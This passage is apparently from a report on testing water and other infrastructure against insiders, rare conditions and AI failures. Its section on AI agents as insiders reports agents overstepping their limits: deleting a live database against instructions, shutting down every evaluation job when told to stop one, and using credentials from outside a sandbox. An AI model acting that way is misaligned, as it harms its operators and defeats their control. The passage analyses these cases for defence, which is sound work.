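Davis Lu was still an employee when he began his sabotage, which makes him a malicious insider in the strict sense. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* gives the official account. Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Ohio from 2007 to 2019. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies the company, from local reporting, as the power management company Eaton. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access,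 Lu began sabotaging the company's systems. He planted code that crashed servers and code that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account. In September 2019 the company put him on leave, and the lockout affected thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and he received a four-year sentence that August.

No test before 2018 could have found code that Lu had not yet written. Later testers could have found it by disabling his account in a staging network and watching what broke, but testers imitating an outside attacker have no reason to try that. A colleague reviewing his code would have had a better chance. The damage was to company servers and logins, and the official account mentions no control system, but a developer who maintains a plant's software has the same kind of opportunity.

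The harm in Kansas was possible because nobody had removed a former employee's access, whereas closing an account set off the harm in Ohio. A utility therefore needs to close accounts promptly and to rehearse closing them on a copy of the system.

### What an exercise can imitate

Testers can easily imitate an insider's access, because the utility can give them an operator's account. Acquiring an insider's knowledge takes longer, but they can read the engineering drawings and spend a few days with a retired engineer. They need that knowledge for the test to cover someone like Boden. Witnesses at his trial said the intruder knew the system in more detail than even the council's technical staff were likely to.

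A tester with two weeks cannot be as patient as a real insider. Lu had worked at his company for about ten years before the sabotage began, and Boden kept going for weeks after the engineers had noticed him. A digital twin can compress a year of small changes into a few hours, but its operators are scripts, which don't gradually get used to a reading that is slightly wrong every day, as people do.

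Two testers can also play a pair of colluding employees and show what the two logins can do together, but not whether any two employees would agree to try it. Professional testers lack an insider's motive and stop when the rules of engagement require it, so their behaviour does not show how many of the staff hold a grudge or need money.

Trust is the hardest thing to imitate in a test. An operator may approve a colleague's odd request over the phone because that colleague has been right for 15 years, but would question a stranger who made the same request. The utility could make the exercise more realistic by having the trusted colleague make the request. However, the operator would then know that a colleague had lied on management's orders, and might hesitate the next time a request was urgent and real.

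A utility also may not do everything to its staff that an attacker would. Offering a real bribe, making threats or exploiting an employee's debts could break the law, and would be wrong even where legal. Secretly watching particular employees raises questions of privacy and employment law. In Germany, for example, works councils elected by employees have a say over technical systems that monitor staff. Milder deception can also backfire. The Guardian reported in 2021 that West Midlands Trains, a British rail operator, had emailed about 2,500 employees with news of a bonus for their work during the pandemic. The email was a security test, and a union condemned it. Employees who resent such a test may stop reporting colleagues who behave strangely.

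### One real alarm in 500

If a test cannot predict who will misuse authority, the utility may hope to catch misuse as it happens with software that flags suspicious commands. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often the real event occurs. Insider misuse is rare, so most alarms would probably be false.

Suppose 1 command in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious commands but also flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. Among 100,000 commands, it will on average raise

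real alarms = 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.005 ≈ 500

so only about 1 alarm in 500 is real. If the plant handles 1,000 commands a day, its operators get about five alarms a day and a real one every 100 days or so. Five alarms a day is not much work. But by the time the real one arrives, the operators may have checked hundreds in a row that meant nothing, and they could easily dismiss it too.

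A test can hide this problem. If testers mix 300 malicious commands with 300 ordinary ones, the same detector raises about 297 real alarms and one or two false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are real. There is a 22% chance that the testers will see no false alarms. The detector is equally accurate in the plant, but malicious commands are rare there, so a larger share of its alarms are false.

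Catching more malicious commands barely helps, because even with a perfect catch rate only about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.001%. By the 3/n rule, the utility could support a claim of that rate by testing about 300,000 legitimate commands without a false alarm. At 1,000 commands a day, ten months of its own records would supply enough commands, provided that nobody had misused the plant unnoticed in that time.

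Watching fewer commands is probably easier. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 could make the water unsafe, and the malicious one is among them, a detector that checks only those 1,000 raises about five false alarms for each real one. Operators can take alarms seriously at that rate.

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, because nobody has good figures. Control Global's *How can Dragos not have OT insider incidents in their OT CERT?* reproduces an appeal for cases by the founder of Carnegie Mellon University's Insider Threat Center, who still wants to know how common insider incidents in OT are. Utilities don't always report them. The Kansas shutdown became public only with the indictment two years later. WaterISAC (2021), which shares security information among water utilities, attributed the delay partly to organisations' reluctance to disclose incidents.

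The 99% figure is also doubtful, because testers can only measure how often the detector catches their own imitation of an insider. Staff can also notice a sign of an attack and mistake it for ordinary work. Idaho National Laboratory counted 58 observable signs of the Kansas attack and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 48 of them in the minutes before the shutdown. But it thought staff were unlikely to flag the login as malicious, because several authorised people used the same account.

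### AI agents as insiders

The example plant's AI agent has a login and is allowed to change setpoints, so it is an authorised insider too. It can do the same damage as a malicious employee even without a malicious motive, and several documented cases resemble an employee's mistake more than sabotage.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's AI coding agent had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent had valid access to the database. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones, so that protecting live data no longer depended on the agent following an instruction. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online reference page about the Anthropic model, describes a similar case. The model was asked to stop one evaluation job and took down all of them across the system,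 despite explicit warnings to be careful. Neither agent seems to have needed to break in, so a test for break-ins alone would have missed both problems.

An agent can also act on a false description of its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A digital twin with an open link to its plant carries the same risk.

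Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Software could search for incidents this rare because nobody had to act on each flag within minutes, as a plant operator would.

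An agent sometimes exceeds its permission by using access that is within reach, as an employee might use a password left on a colleague's desk. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from a test environment that the company had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 also overreached into a real outside software project during a July test by the AI Security Institute, and that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. The figures also matter to ordinary customers, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the generally available Fable 5.2 as the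 same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse.

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, but if the 3.1% rate applied at the example plant and the agent came across 50 such openings, it would have about a 79% chance of using at least one (1 − 0.969⁵⁰). The real rate could be lower, because few plants weaken their defences on purpose. It could also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

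Lapses seem to be much rarer in ordinary work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted them in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal. But an agent that makes a decision every ten minutes makes about 52,600 a year, so a rate of 0.01% would mean about five lapses a year. The utility can do more about the openings than about the agent's restraint, for instance by keeping unneeded credentials out of the agent's reach.

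Agents are easier to test than people in one respect, because testers can put the same agent in the same situation a thousand times without deceiving a colleague or breaking employment law. But an agent can also change more suddenly than a person, because a vendor can replace the model behind its login with a single update. CISA and its partners want logs to identify the AI separately from users and ordinary machines. If an agent shared an operator's login, investigators of a bad setpoint would have trouble telling which of them entered it, as in Kansas, where several people used one account.

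### Least privilege

Under least privilege, each person and program can do only what their job requires. This is the easiest control to test. If the example plant has 12 roles and 400 possible commands, a script in the staging network can try all 4,800 combinations and list the ones the system accepts. A search for unknown attack paths has no such end point. The result applies to the plant only if the accounts in staging have the same permissions as the real ones.

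In Kansas, a read-only login might have been enough for after-hours monitoring, and Travnichek could not have used it to shut anything down. At the example plant, the agent has to set the chlorine target and pump speeds, but it does not need to change alarm settings. Separating those powers is worthwhile because an incorrect alarm setting can hide other damage. On his last night, Boden disabled the alarms at four pumping stations.

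Least privilege cannot stop people from doing harm with the powers they need for their work. Lu's employer had already reduced his access when the sabotage began, but he still had enough to carry it out. The reduction may even have been part of his grievance.

### A second approver

With two-person approval, a command takes effect only after a second person agrees to it. This stops an insider who acts alone, as long as the second person examines the request, and it also catches some honest mistakes.

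Requiring a second person's approval fails if the two people collude, and collusion is easier when the operator can choose the approver. Suppose a plant has 20 operators, each with a 1% chance of being willing to join in sabotage. If software assigns the approver at random, a malicious operator gets a willing one 1% of the time. If the operator can choose, the chance that at least one of the 19 colleagues is willing is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. The true advantage of choosing is smaller because colleagues may report the approach, but random assignment costs almost nothing.

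Routine approval is probably the bigger weakness. If an approver handles 50 requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is malicious, a malicious one will arrive about every five and a half years. Few people read harmless requests attentively for that long. If the approver reads only one request in ten carefully, a malicious request that looks normal at a glance gets through 90% of the time. Approvers who expect a test will read more carefully than usual.

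The utility can measure how often approvers reject wrong requests by mixing a few deliberately wrong ones into normal work, blocking them from reaching the equipment, and counting the rejections. The test is fair if the staff agree to it in advance. Knowing that such requests exist may also keep people reading the requests they approve.

A small plant may have only one person on duty at night and nobody else to approve requests. That person then needs an emergency override, which they could misuse. A second AI agent could approve requests at any hour, but if it runs on the same model as the first, it may make the same mistakes, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

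### Limits on the size and speed of changes

A limit on how fast a setting can change applies to everyone, so nobody has to judge the motive behind a command. Suppose the control system allows the outlet chlorine target to be lowered by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre in an hour. Starting from the usual 1 milligram, an operator would need eight hours to reach the safety limit of 0.2, by which time a new shift may have arrived and looked at the screen. The delay is even more useful with an AI agent. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. A cap on how much a single command can affect would also help, and could have contained the agent that took down every evaluation job when it should have stopped one.

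A patient insider can get around a limit on how fast the target changes. Lowering the target by 0.01 milligrams a day reaches the safety limit in 80 days, and no single step looks suspicious. The utility therefore also needs a floor, such as a rule that the target can never go below 0.5. Testers can check both the rate limit and the floor by requesting forbidden changes and seeing whether the system refuses them.

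The speed limit can do harm in an emergency. If contamination required an increase from 1 to 3 milligrams, a limit of 0.1 milligrams an hour in both directions would make the change take 20 hours. The utility can avoid this delay by applying the limit only to decreases. Fast increases are safe at normal flow because the mechanical limit on the dosing pump keeps the outlet below 4 milligrams.

Somebody also has to be able to change the limits, and that person is an insider. The engineer who set the floor at 0.5 can lower it. A technician who calibrates the chlorine sensor can make the floor ineffective without changing it, by mistake or on purpose. If the sensor reads 0.4 milligrams too high, the controller will hold the reading at 0.5 while the water contains only 0.1. A second sensor would reveal the error if a different technician calibrated it, unless the two technicians were working together.

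## What happens when conditions leave the tested range?

Even without an attacker or a dishonest technician, the example plant can fail if the river, the equipment or the town's demand changes in a way the tests did not cover.

Engineers try to set limits in advance by defining an operating design domain, the range of conditions for which they designed and approved the system. (Makers of self-driving cars usually call it the operational design domain.) For the example plant's learned controller, it might include river water between 2 and 22 °C, mains power and two working chlorine sensors. Engineers should also specify what the controller does when one of these conditions no longer holds, such as alerting the operator and keeping the dose at its last setting.

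The tested range is usually smaller than the domain. For instance, all 300 scenarios may have run with water at 10 °C. A list of separate limits also permits every combination of values within those limits, including untested ones. The list can also omit an important condition. If a new factory upstream releases ammonia, which reacts with chlorine, the plant is operating outside the conditions its engineers had in mind, even though it hasn't crossed any limit they wrote down.

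### Known and unknown scenarios

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with harm from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate. It divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The table gives examples for the water plant.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary summer demand, which the controller handled in tests | A long failure of the dosing pump, which engineers know will leave too little chlorine |
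| Unknown | A festival that doubles demand, which the controller would handle although nobody has checked | A combination of heat and slow flow that nobody has tried |

The standard's goal is to shrink both unsafe groups. A test that reveals a failure moves that scenario from unknown to known, but the plant becomes no safer until engineers change the design or stop the plant from running in those conditions. Passing a test only moves a safe scenario from unknown to known, so the 300 clean runs removed nothing from the unknown unsafe group. They are evidence that the group is small only to the extent that the tested scenarios resembled the conditions the plant will meet.

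### Why learned controllers are exposed

A learned controller derives its rule from examples and is most reliable in conditions that lie between them. Suppose the example plant's controller learned from data in which the river ranged from 5 to 20 °C and the water always took four hours to reach the outlet. At the earlier decay rates of 0.1 per hour in winter and 0.2 in summer, leaving 1 milligram of chlorine per litre at the outlet takes a dose of 1.49 milligrams per litre at 5 °C and 2.23 at 20 °C. The controller has learned a straight line between these two points.

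The decay rate actually doubles with every 15 °C rise, so the correct doses lie on a curve. At 12.5 °C the line gives a dose of 1.86 milligrams instead of 1.76, and the outlet level is 1.06, an error nobody would notice. If a heatwave warms the river to 30 °C, the line gives 2.7 milligrams when the water needs 3.6, and the outlet level falls to 0.76, which is low but still safe.

Now suppose the town's largest factory closes for its summer holiday, so less water flows and the journey to the outlet takes nine hours. At 20 °C, the slow flow alone would leave 0.37 milligrams. Heat and slow flow together leave 0.16, which is below the limit of 0.2. Testers who tried each condition separately would have recorded a pass for both and missed this failure. The training data contained only one travel time, so the controller could not learn how flow affects the dose. The outlet sensor would detect the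 problem when the under-dosed water arrived, but by then another nine hours' worth would be on its way.

Many learned models also output a confidence level with each answer, and it can rise as the inputs become more unusual. A common design combines the inputs into a score s and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. Readings far outside the training data can easily produce a very high score, so the confidence level may be near 100% even where the model's training gives no basis for an answer.

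Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Engineers call it drift when it builds up gradually. If wear cuts the output of the example plant's dosing pump by 1% each month, after a year the pump will deliver about 11% less than the controller commands. A different grade of chemical or a new housing estate could also make the training data misleading.

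A program can detect some kinds of shift by comparing new readings with the training data, but its alarm thresholds must be set carefully. If it raises an alarm whenever any of 20 independent readings falls outside the middle 99% of its usual values, it will raise a false alarm on 18% of checks in ordinary operation. It would also miss the worn pump if it checked only temperature and flow, because those readings look normal. To detect the wear, engineers would have to compare the model's predicted chlorine level with the measured level.

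### Twenty conditions, a million combinations

Heat and slow flow are only two of the conditions that can coincide. Suppose the utility's engineers list 20 conditions that are each present or absent, such as a heatwave, a failed sensor or a pump on backup power. These conditions can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. At one minute per combination, running them all in the twin would take about two years.

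Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both present, both absent, or either one alone), which makes 760 settings in total. Each test fixes all 20 conditions, so it covers one setting of every pair, or 190 settings. Eight well-chosen tests can cover all 760. At least one of the eight would combine heat with slow flow, and it should expose the failure unless another condition in that test hides it.

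Eight tests cover a much smaller share of the settings when groups of conditions are larger. A group of four conditions has 16 settings, and eight tests can cover at most half of them. They can cover at most an eighth for groups of six, and less than 1% for groups of ten. The tests cover eight of the roughly one million combinations of all 20 conditions.

Whether this matters depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. Researchers at NIST examined records of real software failures and counted the conditions each one required. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

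| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pairwise tests could therefore have triggered between 70% and 97% of these failures, and none of the failures needed more than six conditions. A few hundred random tests can cover most settings of six conditions. Each test has a 1 in 64 chance of containing any particular setting, so 300 tests miss that setting with a probability of (63/64)³⁰⁰, or about 0.9%. If each of the example plant's 300 scenarios had set the 20 conditions at random, they would have covered about 99% of the 2.5 million six-condition settings.

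This is a good argument for varying conditions at random instead of leaving them at their defaults. But the NIST figures come from conventional software, where a failure often depends on a few branches in the code. A learned controller can use all its inputs for every output, so its failures may depend on more than six conditions. The records also include only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and both are harder when ten conditions have to coincide. Temperature and flow can also take more than two values. If each condition has five levels, covering every combination of six conditions takes at least 15,625 tests.

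### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask for confirmation that it is making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for a response and added to the congestion. A resident told Fortune (2025) that he found five of them crowding the junction outside his apartment.

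Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In its account, Waymo describes no earlier trial with nearly a third of the city without power. Testing cars one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because it depended on how many cars needed an answer at once.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose, for example, that 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front, even though every car is still behaving exactly as it did in its tests.

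Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to revise its emergency procedures. If the cars now ask for confirmation less often, the queue will be shorter, but some crossings will lose a check the company had added out of caution. The new behaviour needs its own tests, including one with many cars.

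The example plant could have the same problem. Suppose its AI agent asks the operator to check any doubtful sensor, and each check takes two minutes. The operator can easily deal with one faulty sensor, but if a dip in the power supply reset 40 sensors at once, the checks would take 80 minutes.

### The robotaxi that moved again

The other robotaxi case involved a rare sequence of events and only one driverless car, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The accident happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from two investigations that Cruise made public, one each by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

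A pedestrian crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds later. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the Cruise car moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because its software detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

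The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains that the collision software would make the car pull out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others. Pulling over may be sensible after a minor knock from the side, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car.

A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person's. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision. Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Koopman calls these weaknesses functional insufficiencies, the kind of problem that ISO 21448 addresses.

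The evidence about what Cruise had tested is indirect. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, leaves safety processes to engineering specialists. Cruise had planned for collisions in general, since it had designed two responses to them, and the recall covered software produced over two years. But Koopman quotes staff who described tracking the pedestrian in such an accident as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Developers who think of a scenario in those terms are unlikely to have tested it.

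The pedestrian ended up under the car in an unusual way, but a person under a car after a collision is much easier to foresee. Koopman points out that she might have seen the Nissan coming and run back in front of the Cruise car, with no first collision. Testers can therefore start with a person already under the car and check whether the car stays still, without imagining how the person got there.

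California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because, the department said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 units of its driving software. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" in the October accident.

As a broader remedy, Koopman proposes that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects, which would protect a trapped person even if the software misread the accident. In the Cruise case, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged a design that moved away quickly. But cars waiting for human help blocked the streets during the power cut two years later. Engineers cannot assume that one fallback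 will be safe everywhere, so they have to test it under many conditions too.

### A blackout without AI

Conventional systems can also encounter conditions that engineers have not studied. On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

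Grid operators normally plan by the N-1 rule, under which the grid must keep working after it loses any one component. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the operators' calculations showed that the system was N-1 secure throughout that morning. For a grid with 1,000 components, the rule requires 1,000 calculations, while checking the loss of every group of three would require about 166 million.

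The blackout spread through reactive power, which flows in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work but affects the voltage. Absorbing reactive power helps keep the voltage down. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. In the last minute before the collapse, large plants of this kind reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this cut the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars, so the voltage rose.

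A transformer near Granada then tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation, which had also been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The voltage rose further. Within about 20 seconds, protective devices disconnected another 1,655 megawatts, and each disconnection raised the voltage at the remaining plants. The operators had shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, but they switched them by hand and could not connect the unused ones in time. Automatic defence plans disconnected customers as intended, but the plans were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage.

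Some of the conditions that the advance studies had not covered were combinations of factors. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors and says that no earlier blackout in continental Europe's grid had included such a cascade of disconnections and rising voltage. Shortly beforehand, operators had dealt successfully with two episodes of oscillation, but their measures also raised the voltage. Those measures would have appeared successful in a study of oscillations alone.

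*The SO presents its report* (2025), by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, states that the daily calculations always assumed that generators met their voltage-control obligations. The official panel found that some conventional generators had deviated from the requirements, so the calculations assumed better voltage control than the grid actually had. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, and the panel also listed causes on the network side, including the manual reactors. Spain's rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt grid, which left little or no margin before plants disconnected.

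Albustami and Taha conclude that the minute-by-minute course of the blackout was hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand. Power Magazine reports that the panel found its root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. In ISO 21448's terms, much of the danger was already known to at least some people.

The panel recommended automatic switching of the reactors, active voltage control by generators and defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes, but these recommendations are voluntary. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the popular explanations that the grid had too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised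 with the rest of Europe. Engineers who had widened their tests only to cover low inertia would have missed the problem.

### Could wider simulation close the gap?

The utility could respond by simulating many more conditions. Albustami and Taha show that this can work well once somebody understands the mechanism. For each event in a library, their method predicts the voltage at every plant's protective device and checks whether the event would disconnect other plants. They tested it on 185 events in four standard test grids. It flagged all 55 events that full simulations found dangerous, with five false alarms. In a larger simulated grid, under conditions like those in Iberia, it also flagged the drop in output that started the collapse.

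The method can also return an inconclusive result when it lacks enough data. When Albustami and Taha gave it voltage measurements only from the main grid, and none from inside the plants, it was inconclusive for 98% of the plants and certified no event as safe. A utility would do well to require the same of its twin, so that missing data never count as a pass.

But Albustami and Taha acknowledge that the method screens only the events in its library. They validated it against simulations built on the same models and have not yet compared it with field measurements. They knew which mechanism to look for because the blackout had already happened.

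Software can generate combinations of conditions that no engineer would have thought of. A random generator would soon combine a heatwave with slow flow, for example. But it can only vary what the simulator represents. If the twin has no variable for ammonia in the river, none of its runs will contain ammonia, however many there are. Singh and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot on a test rig that does not represent contact with people. They record such contact as residual risk, along with any untested combinations of delays. More runs on the same rig could test those delays, but testing contact with people would require a different rig.

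An engineer may also discard a useful generated scenario because it seems absurd, either deleting it to save time or changing the generator's settings to exclude it. Koopman warns developers not to let their own sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering. The example utility could keep every generated scenario unless someone shows that it is physically impossible.

Testers may also dismiss conditions because each is very rare, although together they are not. Suppose 1,000 different conditions could defeat the example plant's controller, and each occurs about once in 1,000 years. The plant will encounter one of them about once a year. If engineers fix each problem after it appears, in ten years they will have removed about ten of the 1,000, and the plant will still fail about once a year. If 100 similar plants share their incident reports and all make every repair,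 they will remove about 63% of the problems in the same ten years. Incident reports can therefore improve a simulation a good deal by supplying conditions that nobody on the utility's staff had to imagine.

The utility can also test how the controller responds when it leaves its operating design domain, without knowing what will take it there. Testers can feed it a water temperature of 60 °C, which no river would produce, and check that it alerts the operator and stops adjusting the dose. Passing shows that the controller reacts to readings beyond its limits. But the ammonia from the new factory would leave the temperature, the power supply and the condition of both sensors within their limits, so the controller would keep dosing as usual until the chlorine reading at the outlet fell four hours later.

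## Does a pass satisfy the law?

If ammonia from the new factory made the example plant's water unsafe, the utility would have to answer to regulators and possibly to a court. Its 300 clean tests would help its case, but no law discussed here treats passing an adversarial test as compliance. Some of these laws regulate how a company tests, and most also impose duties that begin only when the system is in use.

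The broadest of them is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the amended text. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

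The example utility is a deployer if it buys a finished controller and follows the vendor's instructions. But a company becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A utility that let a general-purpose AI agent set chlorine targets may well be the provider.

### Which AI is high-risk?

AI in infrastructure can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be part of a product, such as a lift, that already falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. For trains, aircraft and now machinery, the Act's requirements apply mainly through each sector's own rules. DLA Piper's *Digital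 Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the machinery change a major one for industrial companies.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to avoid making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience does not qualify, but any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. DLA Piper contrasts a program that saves energy with one that detects dangerous overheating and shuts a machine down.

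The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives examples for infrastructure. The guidelines do not bind courts.

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Control of traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes |
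| Forecasts of electricity demand, with safety functions handled separately | No |
| Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
| Intrusion detection on an energy company's network | No |

Some of the distinctions are very fine. In the European Commission's online list of examples, software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. A grid company could easily describe the same product either way.

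The plant's dosing controller is not among the examples. Its failure could make a whole town ill, which suggests that it is high-risk. But the draft guidelines require a safety component to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a lack of chlorine does not damage pipes. The Act's preamble also describes such components as unnecessary for the system to function, which fits an alarm better than a dosing controller. The argument that the controller is high-risk is probably stronger, because the amended article on health and safety is binding and newer than the draft.

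Under the draft, the classification also depends on whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The mechanical limit on the dosing pump might therefore take the controller out of the high-risk class. But that limit does not protect the town when the controller slows the flow, so the utility would need a backup for that failure too. Having a person approve the AI's decisions would not by itself change the classification.

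Finally, the draft restricts the class to operators that an EU country has designated as critical entities under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same AI system is outside this class when an undesignated operator uses it, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out, but the people drinking the water face the same danger.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament voted for these dates on 16 June 2026, as its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and the Council approved them on 29 June. The EU postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026 partly because the technical standards were late.

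According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A utility could therefore avoid the duties for years by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It is unclear whether retraining the controller every month would count as a substantial modification.

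### What the AI Act requires of a test

Suppose the example plant's controller and agent are high-risk, and the utility is both provider and deployer. Article 9 requires the utility to manage risk throughout the system's life. It has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate the risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse, add any that appear in operation, and take measures against them. It must then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act therefore allows some risk to remain, but a list of passed scenarios does not establish how much is acceptable, so the utility still has to decide that.

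As part of this process, the provider must test the system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. At the example plant, the safe chlorine range is a metric, and a threshold could be that fewer than 1% of the attacks in a defined population succeed. If the utility wrote this threshold down before testing and drew its scenarios at random from that population, 300 clean runs would show with 95% confidence that the system met it. A threshold of 0.1% would need about 3,000 clean runs. The Act doesn't specify a number, but a utility that chose 1% only after seeing its results would not have followed the rule.

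Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Robustness includes coping with faults in the system and its surroundings, so the requirement covers a clogged sensor as well as an attack. The article also lists attacks specific to AI, including manipulation of training data. The 300 scenarios tested a controller that was already trained, so the results do not cover that attack unless the testers also examined where the training data came from.

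The provider must also tell deployers what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested, and which foreseeable circumstances could change them. This comes close to requiring the provider to disclose the limits of its testing. A vendor that knows its chlorine model was not tested at low doses would have to say so in the instructions.

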